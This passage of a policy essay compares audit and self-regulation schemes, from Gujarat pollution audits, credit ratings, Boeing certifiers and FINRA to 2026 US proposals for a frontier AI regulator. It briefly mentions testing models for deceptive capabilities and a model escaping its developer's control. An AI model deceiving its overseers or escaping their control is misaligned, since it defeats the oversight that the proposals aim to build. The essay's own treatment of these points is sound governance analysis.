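The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit from a firm they hired and paid themselves. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent the results to the regulator.

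The scheme's rules sensibly limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which had four parts:

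- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

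To check audits made under the old system, the colleges also retested a sample of the other plants late in the second year. About 56 per cent of those readings were within the legal limits, but auditors had reported that about 85 per cent were, so 29 per cent of readings were false passes. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73 per cent of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The rechecks found only 19 per cent in that range, so it is unlikely that the plants were controlling their emissions to just meet the rule.

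Under the new system, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement can't have come entirely from better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued, with auditors putting 39 per cent of plants just under the particle limit when the rechecks found only 14 per cent there.

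About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also had lower pollution than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations overall and 0.30 for water pollution. For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, an amount equal to twice the legal limit. The estimate for air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. The overall figure of 0.21 is partly due to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it drops to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped.

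The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the worst polluters made most of the reductions. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. An honest audit changes a company's behaviour only if the company expects to be penalised for a bad result.

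Duflo and colleagues could not test each part of the reform separately. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but that comparison was not randomized. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though the benefits depend on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution. The two-year experiment may have been too short for plants or auditors to find ways around the rechecks.

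AI audits would be harder to reform this way. There are only a few frontier AI developers, few qualified auditors and no agreed limit for most dangers, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants, dozens of audit firms and a fixed legal limit for each pollutant. An AI auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where such learning takes a long time. The rechecks should be easier to adopt, since a public laboratory with access to the same model can repeat an auditor's tests.

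### Ratings that the borrower pays for

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but the large agencies began charging borrowers instead in the early 1970s. Moody's changed first, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that while only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

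Duflo and colleagues cite later research with similar results, which compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Borrowers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Unrealistic models and the collapse in house prices contributed to the downgrades, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of payment alone.

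A borrower that shops for ratings can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies score a bond out of 100, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the borrower publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 8.5 points too high on average. A regulator can prevent this by making the borrower disclose every rating it asks for, just as registering tests in advance prevents a drone maker from hiding its failures.

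In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board, rather than the issuer, choose the rating agency for new securities backed by loans, but the final law only told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC did not adopt it. The 2002 reform of company accounting went further on oversight of auditors, giving a new non-profit body the power to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. But companies still choose their auditors, and Congress did not make them rotate audit firms, although three former SEC chairmen had recommended it.

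### Boeing's own certifiers

The Boeing employees who approve technical data for the FAA used to report directly to the agency, which appointed them individually. From 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers, while the FAA supervised the arrangement as a whole.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. It did this in both fatal crashes. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Congressional investigators found that at least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role reported potential undue pressure.

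Many certifiers in the survey saw a conflict between their two roles, and a certifier who angered a manager risked their career at Boeing. The survey doesn't show that pressure kept the four people silent, however. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each new certifier and lets it fine managers who interfere. Boeing still pays the certifiers, so the law improves selection and oversight without removing the financial conflict.

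### Brokers who regulate brokers

Unlike an auditor, a self-regulatory organization (SRO) also writes the standard. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which makes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 securities brokerage firms under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervision. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), the SEC is the only US federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies and oversee them.

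Supporters of self-regulatory organizations (SROs), including several who want a federal one for AI, point out that they combine industry knowledge with government control. A Lawfare article describes SROs as a way for industries to govern themselves through binding rules that the government can approve and change. Members' fees fund an SRO, and it can pay salaries above the federal cap, which would help an AI regulator recruit.

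The main objection to self-regulatory bodies is that members may weaken the rules or their enforcement, as happened at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense.

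In August 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to enforce its rules properly and that dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work (Bureaucracy Times, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules*, 2026). The settlement included 14 commitments, one of which required substantial public and non-industry representation in NASD's governance. This case of capture is well documented. Outsiders discovered the pricing pattern, and officials found influence, weak enforcement and a cost to the public.

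FINRA's later record is mixed. A committee of its own board reported in 2009 that staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 but had not stopped it. The reformed board was already in place, so public members do not guarantee good enforcement. FINRA also runs a public database of brokers' disciplinary records. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used it in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* and found that 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. They could not have made this finding, which reflects badly on the industry, if FINRA had kept the records secret.

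The Cato Institute explains that Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 because of gaps in the performance of securities SROs. The SEC could then review more of the SROs' rules and disciplinary decisions, change their rules and enforce the law directly. Even with self-regulation, the government therefore had to build its own expertise. An agency that can't judge an SRO's rules will depend on the SRO much as it would have depended on the companies.

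### FINRA's request for an industry majority

FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), published in April, describes a board of 22 to 25 members. The chief executive has one seat, the industry has 10 and the public has the rest, which means 11 to 14. According to Bureaucracy Times, FINRA asked the SEC on 2 November to approve a smaller board with an industry majority:

| | Board in April 2026 | Reported proposal |
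| --- | --- | --- |
| Total seats | 22 to 25 | 13 to 20 |
| Public seats compared with industry seats | 1 to 4 more | 1 or 2 fewer |
| Public share, leaving out the chief executive | 52% to 58% | 42% to 47% |

The industry could also gain majorities on the committees that handle nominations and regulatory policy, but the audit committee would keep its public majority. On a 13-seat board, seven industry members could outvote everyone else. On a 20-seat board, ten industry members would need one more vote, possibly from the chief executive.

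FINRA argues that giving up the public majority on its board would make better use of industry expertise, and that the original conflict ended when NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006. It also points to its professional enforcement staff, independent hearings and SEC oversight. The sale does much to address the danger of one body both running a market and policing it, but less to address the finding that dealers had undue influence over regulation, because FINRA still regulates the firms that fund it. FINRA could get more expertise from advisory committees while keeping the public majority. The SEC should ask which decisions the present board got wrong because it had too few industry votes.

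### Why nuclear peer review may not transfer

Supporters of self-regulation often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities set up in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. Teams that include engineers from other utilities visit each plant about every two years, watch staff at work and grade the plant. The heads of the utilities learn one another's grades at a private meeting, so a poor grade hurts the owner's standing among its peers. It also raises the owner's premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when setting them.

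INPO has sometimes been tougher than one might expect of a club of companies. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. When the owner's recovery plan fell short, INPO's president sent the company's board a harsh assessment of its management, and top executives soon left. US plants became much more reliable in the years after INPO was created, but the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, so INPO's effect is hard to separate from the NRC's.

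The political scientist Joseph Rees explained the strength of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. Utilities believed that one more serious accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry. They also mostly served separate regions, so they had little reason to keep safety methods secret from each other. If a utility ignored INPO, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close its plant.

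AI developers share the fear that one disaster would hurt them all, but they compete for the same customers and guard their research closely. An engineer who spent two weeks inside a rival company would learn valuable secrets. Nuclear inspectors know what a well-run reactor looks like, while AI methods change every few months. No US agency can shut down an AI developer the way the NRC can shut down a reactor. INPO's secrecy is also a problem, because outsiders can't check whether its grades are deserved.

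After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the National Commission recommended that the oil industry set up a safety institute modelled on INPO and separate from API, the industry's lobby group. The industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 as part of API, so the new body lacked the independence essential to the INPO model.

### Competing private regulators

Another approach is to let companies choose among private regulators licensed by the government. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Each company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, which would work out how to achieve those results. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw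 the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer that met the standards of an approved private body, known as an independent verification organization, would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball wants these organizations to oversee whole companies, because developers update their models almost weekly and a certificate for one version soon goes out of date. The organizations could also pass safety information between developers who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a group that promotes these organizations.

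These proposals could ease a government's shortage of specialists, but companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose a strict regulator would require $5 million of safety work and a lenient one $1 million, and approval from either brings legal protection worth $50 million. A company would save $4 million by choosing the lenient regulator, and would do so unless it thought the choice carried more than an 8 per cent risk of losing the protection.

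Credit ratings suggest that this danger is real. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, a third large agency, in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. As competition increased, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less accurately. Competition can improve auditors' work if their customers want accuracy, but companies that need a certificate mainly want to pass the audit.

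Hadfield and Clark expect the government to prevent this by checking results. That works for car accidents, which are frequent enough to count, but much less well for a catastrophe that may never have happened before, because a lenient regulator could have a perfect record until the first one occurred. For those risks, the government would have to recheck the private regulators' tests. Assigning developers to regulators at random would also stop them from shopping for a lenient one, but it would remove much of the competition that is supposed to make the system efficient.

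### What the state audit bills require

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have followed the usual model for audits, with each developer hiring its own auditor every year. A state agency would have issued regulations for the audits, and auditors would have had access to unredacted documents. The developer would then have published a redacted version of the report, and the state attorney general could have requested the full one. The bill's provisions on access and publication were strong, but a developer could have replaced an auditor after a critical report, and the bill required nobody to repeat the auditor's work.

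California's SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, is closer to Ball's proposal. In its early 2025 version, the attorney general would approve private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Each body would submit its own plan for limiting risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and so would write much of the standard itself. Developers could choose whether to seek certification and from which body. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the developer could use the certificate as a defence in court.

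That version of SB 813 let the attorney general withdraw approval if a body lost its independence from the AI industry or its methods became obsolete, and it required each body to report to the state every year. But it had no central fund to pay certifiers and no programme of random rechecks, the features that most clearly set the Gujarat reform apart from ordinary audits. The legal defence also made certification mistakes more serious, because an injured person could lose a lawsuit due to a certificate that the developer got by shopping around for a favourable certifier.

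An audit law, such as the one Illinois adopted in 2026, protects the public best if developers can't dismiss an auditor for an unfavourable report and the auditor sends its findings to the regulator and the developer at the same time. Paying auditors from a common fund would not be expensive. If ten developers each needed a $2 million audit, and rechecking a fifth of the work added $4 million in total, a levy would need to raise $24 million a year. That is less than 0.5 per cent of the combined revenue of ten companies that only just meet SB 53's $500 million threshold.

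## Worked assessment: the 2026 proposals for a US regulator of frontier AI

By early December 2026, the United States had five main proposals for overseeing frontier AI developers nationally, and none of them was law:

- *An industry-funded standards body.* Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed it on 14 July, using FINRA, the self-regulatory body for securities brokers, as the model. Developers would submit new models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States. By 17 July the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.
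- *The White House accord.* In late September six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is working out the details.
- *The SAFE AI Act.* Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December.
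- *The MONITOR Act.* Senator Adam Schiff's bill, which came out in the same week as the SAFE draft, would require a licence for each advanced model.
- *The revised FRONTIER Act.* Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan released a revised version in November.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December. A dash in the table below marks a point that neither their comparison nor the November announcement of the SAFE AI Act covers.

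| | Standards body | White House accord | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who defines "safe"? | The new body | Each company | The government | The government, when it grants a licence | No binding federal standard |
| Who holds the facts? | Developers, and the body during its review | Developers and their auditors | Developers and government evaluators on site | Developers and private verifiers | Developers and private verifiers |
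| Who tests? | The new body | Company teams and hired auditors | Government evaluators | Private verifiers | Private verifiers |
| Who pays? | AI companies | AI companies | – | – | – |
| Who has a seat? | Undecided | Federal officials and six companies | – | – | – |
| Who can block a release? | Nobody at first; later, review is a condition of release | Only the company | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by refusing a licence | The government |
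| Who reviews the regulator? | A federal agency, possibly the SEC | Nobody outside the administration | Congress and the courts | Congress and the courts | Congress and the courts |

The last row assumes that the bills leave the usual rights to challenge a federal agency in place.

### The industry-funded body

Hassabis's plan would give one body access to every leading developer's models, so it could compare them using the same tests for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary, access would be voluntary until the process had "proven itself". That condition could reward leniency, because a lenient body that kept every developer satisfied would seem to work better than a strict one that failed a model and lost the developer's cooperation. A law could avoid this by setting a date when review becomes compulsory.

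The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to borrowers paying for their own credit ratings. It recommends separating the definition of "safe" from the testing, and funding the definitions entirely from outside the industry. Companies could still pay for shared testing tools. This would protect the most important decision, but companies could still influence what the body learns through the tools they fund. If they pay for excellent tests of hacking skill and poor tests of deception, the body will know much more about hacking, whatever its definitions cover. The people who write the definitions should therefore also decide which tools to build.

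Public members of the board might also be unable to see the most important results. A test that shows how to attack a power grid would have to stay secret, so some public members would need security clearance to supervise the work. The law should also require the board to keep its public majority, given that FINRA asked in November to give up its own.

### The accord and its auditors

On 3 December the task force and the six companies in the accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) set deadlines for it. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent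 board committee to review compliance.

The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are any standards for them to check. Each company sets its own standards, so a company with strict ones could do worse in its audit than a company with lax ones. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, and none of the dated commitments requires a company to publish the audit or send it to the government. Without changing the law, the task force could ask each company to name its auditor and publish the fee, the standard and the date of the report.

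The accord has also left little public record. The deadlines became public through a White House post on X and an unnamed official who spoke to Semafor. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Unlike a rule made through notice and comment, the accord has no docket, so an investigator has no drafts to compare and no list of requests that the task force turned down.

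Trump has called the accord "morally binding", and the administration may already be doing more than the accord's text suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The White House could use informal approval to help companies that please it or punish those that don't, and outsiders would struggle to tell either from a genuine safety decision.

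The accord's main advantage is speed. The companies agreed to dated commitments about nine weeks after signing it, while most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. The accord is useful as a stopgap, but it leaves the companies in control of the standards, the auditors and the decision to release.

### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Evaluators on site would make it much harder for a company to show the regulator only its successful tests. They could also see, for example, what a company's AI agents are allowed to change on its own computers, which evaluators working from a laboratory in Washington can't.

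Evaluators who spend every day with a company's engineers may come to share their outlook. The New York Fed's teams inside banks had plenty of access before 2008 and still deferred to the banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors after at most seven years. AI evaluators should probably move sooner, but not so soon that they leave just as they have learned how the company works. The evaluators should gather the facts, and a separate team that has no daily contact with the company should recommend whether to block the model.

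The Davis-Besse case, in which the nuclear agency let a damaged plant keep running, shows that senior officials can also be too lenient. All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. The offshore drilling agency and Japan's nuclear regulator had similar conflicts of interest. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could block a model, but would also hear from companies that expected to lose sales. The bill would be stronger if the testing team sent its recommendation to Congress and the Secretary at the same time. The Secretary could still overrule the team, but would have to do so openly.

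SAFE is also the first bill to address the speed of AI development directly. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make each company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers would be hard to enforce without evaluators on site, because they depend on facts that only developers have, such as how much of their research AI already does. The draft also seems to let companies propose the limits. A company would propose a limit it expected to meet anyway, so CAISI should set the limit itself or explain why it accepted the company's figure.

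The 18-month delay is the bill's biggest weakness. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, recent open-weight models matched the best closed ones after 4 to 7 months. At that rate, anyone could download a model with today's most advanced capabilities long before most of SAFE took effect. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but might not yet have evaluators in place to say when to use them. Congress could fix this by starting the access and record-keeping duties before the full safety standards.

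SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This is a useful safeguard against capture because an injured person could sue even if the regulator had done nothing. The bill also includes civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

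### Private verifiers

The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave testing to independent verification organizations, which could hire specialists at salaries the government can't match. Their fees are likely to be the weak point. FRONTIER grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which required each large developer to retain a licensed verifier. That draft applied to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

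Verifiers would have very few potential clients, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at about five. If three verifiers shared five developers, at least one verifier would have no more than one client. That verifier could lose all its income from frontier AI if it failed the client's model. Even Gujarat's pollution auditors, who had hundreds of potential clients, gave many false passes.

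The institute suggests that with so few developers, government testing might be both faster and more independent. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI framework FAQ* (2026), the June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million. (ABC News gave the current funding as $10 million.) The team of 30 evaluators costed earlier would need about $12.2 million a year, so $100 million would pay for eight teams, more than one for each developer. The government might still struggle to hire 240 specialists, even with the draft's special pay authority. But judging by these figures, Congress should not choose private verifiers just to save money.

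What verifiers check matters as much as who pays them. Under the June draft, they would have audited whether developers met the bill's transparency requirements. A company that promised to test for biological risks once a year, and did so, could have passed even if it should have tested every month. The revised FRONTIER Act still has no binding federal safety standards, so it may have the same problem. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the draft's definitions, and whoever decides what counts as acceptable will largely decide how strict the law is.

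MONITOR is better in this respect because the government would have to approve each model. Officials could reject a model even if its verifier had been too lenient, provided they had the staff to spot the problem. Both bills would improve if CAISI assigned the verifiers, paid them from a levy on developers and repeated some of their tests.

### What happens when the regulator falls behind

The proposals also differ in what happens if the regulator can't review every model in time. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and each review takes one team 30 days. A regulator with two teams could complete only 24 of the 30 reviews each year. Under a licensing law like MONITOR, the other six models would have to wait. If the government has to act to stop a release, as appears to be the case under SAFE and FRONTIER, those six could be released without a full review.

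A licence therefore puts more pressure on the developer to provide evidence, much as the FCC's Carterfone decision did when it made AT&T justify its ban. It also protects the public better against irreversible harm. But a queue creates pressure to approve models quickly and hurts companies with little cash the most. A licensing law should therefore cover only the most dangerous models, set a deadline for each review, and let the regulator extend the deadline if it publishes a reason. The law should also fund enough evaluators to meet the deadlines, or extensions will become routine.

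### State law as a second check

The June draft would have replaced state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, with federal versions. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that overriding state law made it harmful on balance. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the November revision of FRONTIER instead sets a federal minimum. As of 4 December, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

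A federal minimum that states can exceed makes capture harder, because a company that weakened the federal regulator would still have to comply with stricter state laws. In November, for example, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. Companies may face conflicting duties, but Congress could deal with those one by one. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking for such a minimum, along with compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

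The bills also moved away from what at least one developer had proposed. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. All three later bills would let the government block such a model, which is evidence that Anthropic didn't write this part of them, though it doesn't rule out influence elsewhere. The leaked draft is unusually useful for tracing such influence, because anyone can compare its definitions and exemptions with those in later versions of the bills.

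### How the designs rank

On design alone, SAFE is the strongest because the government would set the standard, see the facts and run the tests. MONITOR comes second. Its licensing requirement is stricter than SAFE's power to block, but officials would rely on tests run by others. FRONTIER comes third because it has neither government testing nor a binding standard. The standards body, in its July form, comes fourth. It would rank above FRONTIER if a law guaranteed its access, its public majority and independent funding for its definitions. The accord comes last because the companies control most of the decisions in the table.

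This ranking depends partly on funding. If SAFE's evaluators relied on fees that developers could reduce by releasing fewer models or moving them abroad, they would have a reason to be lenient. A fixed levy or general taxation would remove that reason. MONITOR could also rank above SAFE if the government repeated enough of the private tests and SAFE's evaluators had no protection against growing too close to their hosts.

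### Whether the country needs a national regulator

One objection is that companies can manage these risks by agreement. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described a system of internal risk reviews, outside auditors and boards that independently read the auditors' reports. But he also called the accord "a start" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026), which supports beginning with voluntary measures and leaves room for a regulator later.

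Company boards have good reasons to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but weaker reasons to prevent harm that falls mostly on other people or to delay a model when a competitor is about to release one. An agreement also can't bind a developer that refuses to sign it. Voluntary audits would be a better substitute for regulation if the companies published them in full and agreed in advance to hold back any model that failed.

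### Constitutional limits on delegation

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, has pointed out that the Constitution limits how much government power Congress can delegate to a private body. This is a serious problem for a FINRA-style regulator. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel a member firm before the SEC could review the decision. If a private AI body could keep a model off the market without government review, developers would have a strong case against it.

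The limits still allow private help. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund that a private non-profit company helps the FCC to run, partly because the FCC makes the final decisions. A private body could therefore test models and recommend whether to block them, as long as a federal agency made the decision. By this measure SAFE carries the least constitutional risk of the designs, and MONITOR should carry fairly little if officials do more than sign off on the verifiers' findings. The agency would need its own experts to review those findings properly, and hiring them would also solve much of the capture problem.

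### The case for existing agencies

A third objection is that the government already has agencies that understand dangerous technology. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the national standards agency, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI. Each level would require certain safeguards, as nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels do. The agencies would publish the levels within six months. Independent examiners inside the companies would then check the safeguards, as examiners do at big banks and nuclear plants.

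These agencies already employ people with security clearances who know about weapons and disease, and most of that expertise doesn't come from AI companies. A company would also find it harder to win over six agencies than one. But some of the agencies are the companies' customers. The framework notes that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work, and a buyer that wants a model soon may not want a strict test. Shared responsibility can also leave gaps. A health agency would take on biological risks, but no existing agency is obviously responsible for dealing with a model that escapes its developer's control.

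Existing agencies would probably help most by writing the definitions and setting the hazard levels. That would keep the job away from both the developers and a new regulator that works with them every day. One agency should then be responsible for testing the models and deciding whether to block them, so that Congress and the public know whom to blame if a dangerous model gets through.
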